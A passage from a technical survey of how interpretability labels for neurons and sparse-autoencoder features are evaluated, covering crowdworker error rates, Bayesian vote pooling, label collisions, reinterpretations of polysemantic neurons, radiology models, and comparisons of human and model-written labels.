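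A rating shows that a person thinks there is a pattern, but the person may not have found the right one. Marks's team also remarked that annotators tend to name topics and overlook grammar. That matters for these circuits because several of them handle subject-verb agreement. Some of their features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others mark where a relative clause begins or ends. A rater looking for a shared topic could find none in such a feature's passages and give it a low rating, even though its role is precise.

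### How often crowdworkers are wrong

Researchers can directly measure the errors crowdworkers make when checking someone else's label if they already know what the images contain. Oikarinen and colleagues reported a 13% error rate in the first version of their study, a 2025 workshop paper. The later version, *Beyond Top Activations*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, reports a rate of about 23%.

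The 2026 validation collected 54,000 judgments, using 10 neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine workers per image. The team compared these judgments with the official labels in ImageNet, a large collection of categorized photographs. The team had chosen classes that it considered relatively clear, but some of the official labels are wrong or ambiguous, so the workers were not responsible for all of the 23%.

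Strict entry requirements didn't prevent these errors. Every worker had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. But they were paid five cents to check 15 images, which took about 15 seconds.

Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.395 for the workers in the validation and 0.774 for three members of the research team who rated a sample for the same neurons. The images and labels were therefore clear enough for careful people to agree on most of them. The researchers knew more than the workers and also put in more effort, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to their higher agreement.

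Kappa fell to 0.274 and 0.191 for the two models in the main study, where the labels came from automated methods. Some of those labels were impossible to check against a photograph because they didn't describe anything visible, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which MAIA sometimes returned.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

When a concept is rare, even a 13% error rate can make most of a worker's ticks wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard, and a worker is wrong about 13% of the images with lizards and 13% of those without. The worker correctly ticks 87 images and wrongly ticks 1,287, so only about 6% of the ticks are right. With the newer error rate of 23%, the worker ticks 77 images correctly and 2,277 wrongly, so about 3% are right.

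More votes help if the workers make their mistakes independently. The odds that an image contains the lizard start at 1 to 99. If η is the error rate, each "yes" multiplies those odds by (1 − η)/η, which is about 6.7 for a 13% error rate and 3.3 for 23%:

| Unanimous "yes" votes | Chance the concept is present, 13% errors | Chance the concept is present, 23% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
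| 2 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 56% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% |

Majority voting discards some of this information because it treats a 2–1 vote for "yes" the same as a 3–0 vote. If each worker errs 23% of the time, the chance that the lizard is present is 3% after a 2–1 vote and 27% after a 3–0 vote. The majority of three such workers is still wrong about 13% of the time, so it is no more reliable than one worker with the lower error rate.

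The team's alternative is to calculate the probability that the concept is present, using Bayes' rule. If *k* of *m* workers say "yes" and π is the probability before anyone votes, then

P(present | votes) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

The correlation then uses this probability in place of a yes or no. The team tried setting π to a fixed 5% for every image and to an estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. If SigLIP estimates a 40% chance that an image contains the concept, a 2–1 vote raises that to 69%, but if it estimates 0.1%, the same vote raises it only to 0.3%.

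The weak assumption here is that workers err independently. If all workers erred independently on 23% of images, whether or not the concept was present, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.29, but the validation found 0.395. Workers may tend to fail on the same difficult images, or they may miss concepts more often than they see ones that aren't there. If they do fail on the same images, three "yes" votes are weaker evidence than the table indicates, because workers who all mistake a newt for a lizard will agree with each other. The team also tried a model with a separate error rate for each combination of image and concept. It did slightly worse, and the team suggests that even nine votes per image may be too few to estimate so many rates.

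### Choosing which images to show

Noise adds to the cost, and so does the need for judgments across the whole dataset to calculate a correlation. Checking one label against 50,000 images costs about $600. A uniform sample of 180 images would be cheap, but it would contain only about two examples of a concept found in 1% of images. Simply adding top-activating images to the sample would bias the result toward recall.

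*Beyond Top Activations* uses importance sampling, which shows workers more of the informative images and then corrects for having done so. Correlation is the average product of two standardized quantities, the neuron's activation *ā* and the presence of the concept *c̄*. The best sampling plan picks each image *x* with probability

*q*\*(*x*) ∝ |*ā*(*x*) · *c̄*(*x*)|

The team doesn't know *c̄* until the workers have voted, so it substitutes SigLIP's estimate. It mixes this plan (80%) with uniform sampling (20%) so that every image has some chance of selection. The calculation then weights each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, so an image 50 times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counts one fiftieth as much.

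According to the *Beyond Top Activations* abstract, importance sampling cuts the number of images by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian pooling cuts the number of votes per image by a factor of about three. Together they cut the cost of evaluation about 40-fold, so the full study cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. These figures replace the larger savings reported in the paper's first version.

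The saving depends heavily on whether SigLIP recognizes the concept. The team grouped 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's accuracy, measured as AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average relative error in the estimated correlation with 180 images per neuron:

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Uniform sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
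| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Importance sampling reduces the error about sevenfold when SigLIP is nearly perfect, which is when human judgments are least necessary, and barely at all when SigLIP is close to guessing. Across the validation, SigLIP alone had an error only about 15% higher than the human study. The team estimated that using SigLIP alone was best for anyone collecting fewer than 100 judgments per label, and that using human judgments alone was best above about 1,000.

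The pooling step can make labels worse for concepts that SigLIP fails to recognize. If SigLIP wrongly gives a concept a 0.1% chance of being present, workers with a 23% error rate need six unanimous "yes" votes to raise that probability above 50%. The main study collected only three votes per image, so SigLIP's error could override even a unanimous "yes" from the workers, who are supposed to catch what it misses.

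### Which labeling methods won

The main study covered 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Five automated methods labeled each neuron, giving 1,000 labels, and three workers checked each label against 180 images. The team had chosen the five methods in a preliminary round scored by SigLIP. It excluded MILAN, whose correlations were only 0.092 and 0.019 on the two models.

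Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose from existing concepts. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and MAIA use language models to write free-form labels. These are the average correlations with each of the two starting probabilities:

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP estimate | ResNet-50, fixed 5% | Transformer, SigLIP estimate | Transformer, fixed 5% |
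|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. However, the version in the study used SigLIP to choose its labels, so SigLIP's estimates may have favored it in the evaluation. The columns with the fixed 5% are a fairer test because they don't use SigLIP to pool the votes. In those columns, Linear Explanations still beat INVERT, DnD and MAIA by a statistically significant margin on both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant on either (*p* = 0.06 and 0.43).

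The team thinks this is because Linear Explanations was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD focus on the strongest activations, so their labels are often too specific. The quality of their labels also varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA ran on GPT-4o and DnD on Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, so newer models might write more consistent labels. But they might not fix the excess specificity, which comes partly from the choice of images. The team expects methods based on language models to do better on SAE features, because top-activating images represent those features more completely.

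Even the winning correlations were low, partly because many of the neurons have no good one-phrase label. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. The transformer had several much clearer neurons, with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only on Alpine ibex and mountain goats.

### Labels that lay raters can check

Oikarinen's team acknowledges that crowdworkers may favor simple labels. The team told workers who didn't know what a "ground beetle" was to search for pictures of one, but a worker spending a second per image is unlikely to do that often.

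A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a neuron activates on all ground beetles and nothing else, ground beetles appear in 1% of images, and other beetles appear in another 1%. "Ground beetle" is then a perfect label and "beetle" is too broad. With one vote per image and no pooling, the expected correlations are:

| Worker errors | "Ground beetle" | "Beetle" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.70 |
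| 23% for both labels | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 23% for "ground beetle", 5% for "beetle" | 0.13 | 0.35 |

When workers' judgments are equally noisy for both labels, the correct label has almost no advantage over the broad one. If workers also find the broad label easier to check, it beats the correct label by a wide margin. Pooling votes would reduce the noise, but the study's method assumes the same error rate for every label, so it does not correct for some labels being harder to check than others.

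This could have contributed to the low scores of MAIA and DnD, whose free-form labels may be harder to check than a single familiar concept. It probably wasn't the main cause, because Linear Explanations also beat both methods in the preliminary round, which was scored by SigLIP without human raters.

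## Labels written by specialists

Interpretability researchers can look well beyond the top-activating examples and spend minutes on a feature, while crowdworkers spend seconds. The largest public collection of researchers' labels comes from Marks and colleagues, who labeled SAE features of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann examined how often these labels repeat.

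### One label for many features

McCann calls it a collision when several features have the same label. Of the 722 features, 593 (82%) share a label with at least one other. The 235 distinct labels cover about three features each on average. This average understates the problem because a few very common labels account for most of the repetition. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen feature shares its label with more than 20 others on average.

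The table shows some of the most common labels. A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3:

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| plural inanimate nouns | 19 | 9 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

To measure how well the labels identify features, McCann uses information theory. Picking out one of *N* equally likely features takes log₂ *N* bits. If *n*ₐ features share label *a*, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ *n*ₐ bits to find the right one. The labels therefore supply

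*I* = log₂ *N* − Σₐ (*n*ₐ/*N*) log₂ *n*ₐ

Identifying one of eight equally likely features takes 3 bits. Suppose four of the features are labeled "plural nouns", two are labeled "she", and the other two each have a unique label. A reader who knows a feature's label still lacks an average of (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the labels supply 1.75 bits, or 58% of the total.

The labels supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify one of the 722 features, or 70%. Every label could still be correct, since this percentage doesn't measure accuracy. Part of the shortfall arises because there are only 235 labels, which could supply at most 7.88 bits even if all were equally common. The rest, about 1.2 bits, arises because some labels are used far more than others.

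The calculation assumes that the label is all a reader has. In practice, a researcher who is looking at a feature also knows its model and its site. If the 101 "plural nouns" features were spread evenly over their 18 sites, the label and the site together would narrow the choice to about six. The ten "she" features are a more serious collision because they are all in one site. (McCann's text describes the 18 sites as 18 layers, but the caption of the full table defines them as combinations of layer and component.)

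The reported totals don't add up either. The collection has 470 labeled features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, 747 in total. McCann mentions removing one duplicate, which would leave 746 instead of the reported 722. The paper doesn't explain the other 24 missing features, but they are only about 3% of the total and would be unlikely to change the overall results.

### Features chosen for their grammar

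Much of the repetition probably comes from how Marks and colleagues chose the features. They wanted to know which features a model uses for particular tasks, and one of the main tasks was making a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of inputs that differ only in number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated how much each feature affects the choice of verb. This indirect effect is

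IE = *m*(*x* | *a* = *a*′) − *m*(*x*)

Here *x* is the first input, *m* is log P("are") − log P("is"), and *a* is the feature's activation. The first term is the value of *m* when the researchers replace *a* with *a*′, the feature's activation on the second input. A feature has a large effect only if its activation differs between "teacher" and "teachers" and that difference affects the choice of verb. A specialist who labels such features will naturally write about singulars and plurals.

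The labels fit this explanation. Of the 15 most common, 13 mention singular or plural. Those 13 cover 307 features and account for about 2.1 of the 2.85 missing bits. McCann also reports that the labels supply 81% of the necessary information for Pythia but only 62% for Gemma, and attributes the difference largely to the Gemma features being concentrated in one conceptual area. Features drawn at random from an SAE would probably have more varied labels.

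McCann also misses some collisions by counting only labels with exactly the same wording, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels. Treating them as one would put 41 features under a single label.

A shared label can also be the right choice. Marks and colleagues were trying to explain circuits, which is easier if features with the same role have the same label. Their summary of one 86-node circuit groups the features by role, such as promoting a particular verb form.

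In another experiment, the team tested whether a person's judgments about features were good enough to repair a classifier. The classifier was supposed to recognize people's professions, but in its training data gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the features that influenced the classifier and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier afterward raised accuracy for profession to 93.1%. The person had to recognize that a feature was about gender, but didn't need to tell it apart from other features about gender.

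### What the short labels leave out

The labels average three words, and the specialists sometimes put further detail in an optional notes field. The notes for features labeled "plural nouns" include "algebra contexts", "multiple languages" and "mainly in PPs, object position. not sure if spurious" (a PP is a prepositional phrase). Some of these features therefore have identical labels only because the details that distinguish them are in the notes.

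Of the 70 notes, 39 contain a word that McCann classes as hedging, such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". That is 56% of the notes and 5% of the features. People tend to add a note when a label seems inadequate, so the 56% is weak evidence about the features without notes.

McCann expects labels written by language models to collide at least as often, and probably more, arguing that explainer models see fewer activations than the specialists did and that the usual scores reward generic labels. The prediction is reasonable, but McCann did not measure collisions among machine labels and lists this as a limitation. The human labels came from an unusually narrow set of features, so a fair comparison would need people and models to label the same ones.

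### Testing a label against neighboring features

A detection score can't reveal collisions because it tests a label on one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label separates a feature from others that behave similarly.

The first step is to find the *k* features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature *f*. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, applied to the texts that activate each feature. For each neighbor *g*, the method then draws pairs of texts. One text, *t*⁺, activates *f* but not *g*, and the other, *t*⁻, activates *g* but not *f*. A judge model reads the label and estimates the probability *J* that *f* is active on each text. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

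*S* = (1/*k*) Σ_g P[ *J*(*t*⁺) > *J*(*t*⁻) ]

Suppose feature *f* responds to plural nouns in algebra and feature *g* to plural nouns in news reports. If the label is "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer either text, so the score is about 0.5. If the label is "plural nouns in algebra", the judge should get nearly every pair right.

Passages that activate a neighboring feature, which EleutherAI suggested using as negatives, might also activate the original feature. The discrimination score avoids this problem by leaving out any text that activates both. But then a pair can't be tested if one feature is a narrower version of the other. If *g* responds to all plural nouns and *f* only to those in algebra, every text that activates *f* also activates *g* and is left out. Large SAEs tend to split broad features into narrow ones, so this could happen often.

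McCann estimates that a test with eight neighbors and four pairs for each would take about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That seems too high, because the 32 pairs require 64 judgments, while EleutherAI's detection test used 70 passages per feature. Finding the neighbors adds some computation. How the score would perform in practice is more uncertain, because McCann proposed it without applying it to any features.

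The paper also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. An explainer model could avoid this penalty by making each label unique with a meaningless word, so the correction would work only as long as nobody optimized for the corrected score.

### Blinded ratings

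Before large collections of labels existed, researchers often rated how understandable a feature was. In 2023, Anthropic rated units of a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. SAE features scored far higher, and the rater was blinded, so the ratings could not reflect a preference for them. Google DeepMind also used blinded raters in its 2024 paper on gated SAEs, a modified design, and found that gated SAE features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

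Blinding is a good safeguard when researchers compare their own method with an older one, but it doesn't correct for assumptions that the raters share, such as what a neuron could plausibly represent. A rating of 0 may mean that the neuron is incoherent, or that the rater was looking for the wrong kind of pattern.

### The cats-and-cars neuron

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and may be an example of such an error. For years researchers cited it as evidence that networks put unrelated concepts in one neuron.

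The LessWrong post *what are polysemantic neurons* explains how to test whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars represents a property they share. If the neuron represented sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. According to the post, researchers ran experiments like this and found that such neurons responded only to cats and cars. But these experiments can only rule out properties that researchers think to test.

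Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper that made these cases well known, now thinks the field misread them. He calls his essay making this argument informal and a "working hypothesis". *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, describes the new reading in detail. On this reading, the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects V-shaped outlines. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push its activation in the negative direction.

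The article traces the original mistake to the tools of the time. Researchers relied on feature visualization, in which an algorithm gradually changes an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team instead constrained the algorithm to follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also studied what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it.

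If the new reading is right, the specialists, despite their expertise, described the neuron in terms of objects when it was responding to a shape. "Cat" and "car" are the obvious words for what the pictures show, and a crowdworker would probably have chosen them too. The label may have lasted partly because it was well known.

However, "V shape" is also a human category, and the team chose it after looking at images that activate the neuron, so it needs the same test as any other label. A few examples, such as the fireboat, can't show how often the label fails. Researchers could measure its precision and recall by collecting new images of V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, along with images of cats and cars with no V visible.

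The article reports a second reinterpretation with a stronger kind of evidence. In InceptionV1, a signal for cars appeared to spread into a group of neurons thought to detect dogs. After tracing the signal and switching off parts of the circuit, Cammarata's team concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Most training images of such objects show dogs, so visualizations of the neurons were full of dogs. Unlike an interpretation based only on images, this one predicts what happens when researchers disable a neuron.

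### Chains of related meanings

Cammarata argues that many puzzling neurons, rather than having one hidden property, grow by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its response from one thing to something related, and from there to something else. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an example from vision, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends its response to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

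Such neurons are hard to label because, although each step in the chain makes sense, no short phrase covers the flowers and the broccoli without also covering a great deal that doesn't activate the neuron. Labelers may also see a chain where none exists, since a person with some imagination can connect almost any two things in three or four steps. The strongest evidence for a chain would be a record of the neuron acquiring each response in order during training. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow in this way and says the pattern has held everywhere so far.

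How many neurons count as understandable depends on what an expert accepts as one explanation. Cammarata's essay examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on the thresholds, especially on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the median score of 0 in 2023, because the model, the tools and the standard were different.

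The audit tools can also make a neuron seem harder to explain than it is. A neuron for the Titanic was often active where the next word was "boat", but it seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool only analyzed the text before the activation. A specialist using the same tool would probably have missed the pattern too.

### Replies to the rereading

The essay drew both praise and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, paraphrases several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked with Huang on the audit of OpenAI's labels, said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting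 but not a significant update. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If a computation depends on hundreds of neurons together, labeling each one would not explain it.

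These criticisms are about the whole field and don't test the V-shape reading. The technical follow-ups are also about other models. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons language models need per token, which doesn't show what any one neuron means. Shone and Dunlap, who come closer to the question of unrelated concepts, found that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That fits Cammarata's general view, but a result about the outputs of language models can't show what an image neuron from 2014 detects.

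### A radiology model labeled from text

An interpretability researcher may not know how to read a chest X-ray, just as a crowdworker may never have heard of a ground beetle. General-purpose language models may also lack specialist knowledge, and this concern shaped *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of a radiology report from chest X-rays. MAIRA-2 can also use earlier images and reports for the same patient.

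The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of a middle layer of MAIRA-2, a model that processes images and text together. GPT-4o then labeled each feature from 50 examples, half from the top tenth of the feature's activations and half on which the feature was inactive. The team gave GPT-4o only the text from these examples, because earlier studies had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models interpret X-rays.

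Working from the reports instead of the X-rays keeps the explainer from basing labels on misread images, but if a feature responds to something visible in the X-ray that the report doesn't mention, the explainer has no direct evidence of it. Even when the report mentions a finding, the explainer can't tell whether the feature responds to the finding in the image or to the words for it.

Evidence from another kind of scan suggests that the blind spot could be large. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They selected features that predict later disease and found that nearly half of the image features among them were not consistently documented in the accompanying reports. Abdominal CT scans differ from chest X-rays, and these features were not a random sample, so the proportion for MAIRA-2 could be quite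 different.

Bouzid and colleagues scored their labels by detection, using 200 new examples per feature and a language model as the scorer. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while about 7,500 (46%) were below 0.5. Even 0.75 is not a demanding threshold, because on a balanced test set a scorer that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). The activating examples all came from the top fifth of each feature's activations, so the scores don't measure how well the labels describe weak activity.

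The best labels describe things that radiologists write about in recognizable ways. A label about placing or removing chest tubes scored 0.96, and one about reports that use the word "however" scored 0.93. Recall was consistently higher than precision across features, which the team takes as a sign that the labels are too general.

The weakest labels often describe radiology reporting as a whole. GPT-4o gave 17 features the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which scored 0.50, and gave six others a nearly identical label, which scored 0.40. It seems to have described the task when it found no pattern. Some of these features may respond to something in the images, and others may have no simple meaning.

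The 17 identical labels confirm McCann's expectation that machine labelers sometimes give different features the same label. But counting exact matches would be a poor way to compare people with models. Among the 61 features that scored above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repetitions, including the pair "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" and "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis" (atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung). McCann's method would count these two as different labels. Specialists who write three-word labels will also repeat themselves exactly far more often than a model that writes whole sentences, even if both are equally vague.

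### Checking medical labels

Detection scores for MAIRA-2 measure whether one language model can use another's label, not whether a radiologist would accept the label or whether two radiologists would choose the same one. Bouzid and colleagues cite earlier pathology work by Le and colleagues (2024), who qualitatively validated several tissue patterns that an SAE had found in an image model. A qualitative check can show that a specialist finds a label believable, but it doesn't produce an agreement rate.

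Steering is another way to check labels. Bouzid and colleagues strengthened or weakened individual features while MAIRA-2 wrote reports. They then used a language model to judge whether each report changed as the label predicted and whether anything else changed. The results were mixed, even though the team had picked features with high detection scores.

Holland and colleagues could compare their features with patients' later disease outcomes, which came from neither the network nor the labeler. They started with 4,285 features and kept the 397 that significantly predicted at least one of 141 disease outcomes one to four years after the scan. Of the 4,463 associations, 69% replicated in a separate group of patients at the same site and 74% replicated at a second site.

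One feature, labeled as liver cirrhosis and varices (swollen veins), predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. Each increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds of a later diagnosis by 1.64 to 2.55. This fits the label, since cirrhosis is a known risk factor for liver cancer, but it would also fit "advanced liver disease" or several other labels. The odds ratios show that the feature carries medical information, but they don't depend on how it is labeled. A clinician would have to examine the patients' records to choose between those labels.

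## People and language models labeling the same features

In 2023 OpenAI reported that more capable explainer models wrote higher-scoring labels in its GPT-2 project, but even GPT-4's labels scored lower than those of human contractors. GPT-4 also did the scoring, so wording that suited GPT-4 should have had an advantage.

In July 2024, EleutherAI compared human and model labels for SAE features of GPT-2. Its researcher Gonçalo Paulo labeled 35 features, while language models of different sizes labeled 350. More capable models wrote higher-scoring labels, and EleutherAI concluded that model labels are similar to human ones. That conclusion was based on comparing scores, though, and two labels can score the same while describing different things. EleutherAI also cautioned that Paulo did not always aim for high detection and fuzzing scores, and that labels people find good might need a different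 kind of score.

Paulo and colleagues published figures for a later experiment. These are median scores, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer:

| Labels written by | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random label from another feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
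| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The larger models match the person on fuzzing and detection, and the smallest model scores about 0.05 lower. The person does slightly better on the embedding score, which measures how well a small text-embedding model can match labels to passages.

A tie like this could mean that the labels are equally good or that the test can't tell them apart. When Llama 8B scored the labels written by Llama 70B, their median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69, about the same as for labels written by Llama 8B and scored by Llama 70B. A weak scorer can therefore hide the difference between a good label and a mediocre one, and Llama 70B may have hidden some of the difference between the person and the best models.

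Sample size is another problem. The middle half of the human fuzzing scores lies between 0.66 and 0.85, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.14. If scores in the GPT-2 experiment varied as much, the average for 35 human labels would have a margin of error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the gap between Llama 8B and Llama 70B.

Models labeled less well than people in the 2023 comparison and about as well as people in the 2024 one. But the later work used SAE features instead of neurons, different scores, and a researcher instead of contractors. Any of these changes could have closed the gap without better models.

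### Complaints about the scorer

Volunteers on Neuronpedia have also written labels and compared their scores with GPT's. Several complained in the site's comments that the scorer ranked the wrong label higher. One wrote that "the correct answer got a very low ranking", and another described a top-scoring label as "accurate by overgeneralizing". A third saw GPT's label score highest despite missing an important part of the pattern, then tried different phrasings to see which would score better.

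These comments are few and undated, and people who lose to a machine have a reason to blame the scorer. But one volunteer who held the top score said that someone else's label was better, which disappointment is less likely to explain. The comments fit the known bias toward broad labels. They also show that some volunteers aiming for a high score adjusted their wording to suit the scorer.

### High agreement on predictions, lower agreement on scores

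A person and a model can write different labels and still make the same predictions from them. In *C2R*, which introduces a new way to train SAEs, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had both people and models label features and predict activations from the labels. Three annotators each looked at 15 activating texts for each of 30 features, wrote a label of at most 30 words, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. An explainer model labeled the same features from the same texts, and GPT-5-mini made predictions from the explainer's labels.

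Each person made 450 predictions. The match rates imply the number of disagreements with GPT-5-mini:

| Annotator | Matching predictions | Disagreements | Correlation of feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |

The average match rate between individual predictions is 97.3%, while the average correlation between feature scores is 0.74. A feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are correct, so one disagreement changes the score by 1/15, or 0.067.

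That is a large step because the scores are so close together. The SAE designs in the paper have average scores between 0.88 and 0.92, so a typical feature gets 13 or 14 predictions right. Suppose the model gets 15 right for ten features, 14 for another ten and 13 for the last ten, and a person disagrees with it on 12 of the 450 predictions:

| Model's correct predictions | Person gets 15 | Person gets 14 | Person gets 13 |
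|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (10 features) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 14 (10 features) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 13 (10 features) | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Human and model predictions agree in 438 of 450 cases (97.3%). Yet the correlation between their scores is only 0.67, because the scores for 12 of the 30 features differ by one step on a three-step scale. If the model's scores had been spread evenly from 8 to 15, the correlation would have been about 0.96 with 12 similar disagreements.

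The high match rate probably isn't due to features being rarely active either. The paper prints a sample test for a feature that responds to round shapes, and six of its 15 texts contain "round" or "circular". If about 40% of the texts in a typical test activate the feature, chance alone would produce 52% agreement, and a match rate of 97.3% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.94.

But most of the texts in that sample are easy. One lists countries in Africa and Asia, and another is about traders' mindsets. The labels "words for round shapes" and "the words 'round' and 'circular'" would lead to the same answer on nearly all of them. The exception is a text about the eleventh round of a racing season, which fits only the second label. With so few texts like that, people and models can agree on almost every prediction even if they disagree about what the feature represents.

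The annotators also had the advantage of seeing the activating texts before they made their predictions, while GPT-5-mini saw only a label. A person could recognize a pattern without having put it into words, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the person's label was good. Having each annotator predict from a label written by another person or by the model would have helped separate how well people write labels from how well they use them.

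Jin and colleagues use GPT-5-mini in place of people. This is reasonable for detecting large differences in average score, such as the gap between the weakest SAE design, at 0.876, and the others, all above 0.91. It is much less convincing for ranking single features or detecting small differences. The top two designs differ by 0.003, which is about six predictions in a test of 128 features with 15 texts each. Jin and colleagues claim only that the new training method leaves interpretability about the same.

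### People using machine-written labels

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave people harder choices. An annotator read a label and two texts with similar meanings, then picked the text that fit the label. One text activated the feature strongly, and the other didn't activate it at all. Three annotators judged 50 features each, without knowing where the labels came from.

SAEExplainer is a language model that labels a feature from its direction inside the network instead of from example texts. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, and is then rewarded for labels that another model can use to write texts that activate the feature. The comparison included Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about a network's activations, and three sets of labels from Neuronpedia.

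Guessing would get 25 of 50 right. If a share *d* of the labels settle the choice and people guess on the rest, their accuracy is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, so *d* is twice the accuracy minus 1:

| Labels from | Average correct out of 50 | Labels that settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 31.00 | 24% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 63% |
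| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |

By this estimate, only about a quarter of the default labels were precise enough to be useful. For example, Neuronpedia's default label for one feature in the paper describes coding syntax and web development, while SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. Someone with only the default label couldn't tell whether a passage about Dart or one about HTML would activate the feature.

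Better explainer models fix more than vague labels, but they can also make specific mistakes. GPT-5 labeled another feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a text written to fit that label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer labeled it as film titles with the word "Hates", and a text written to fit that label activated it strongly.

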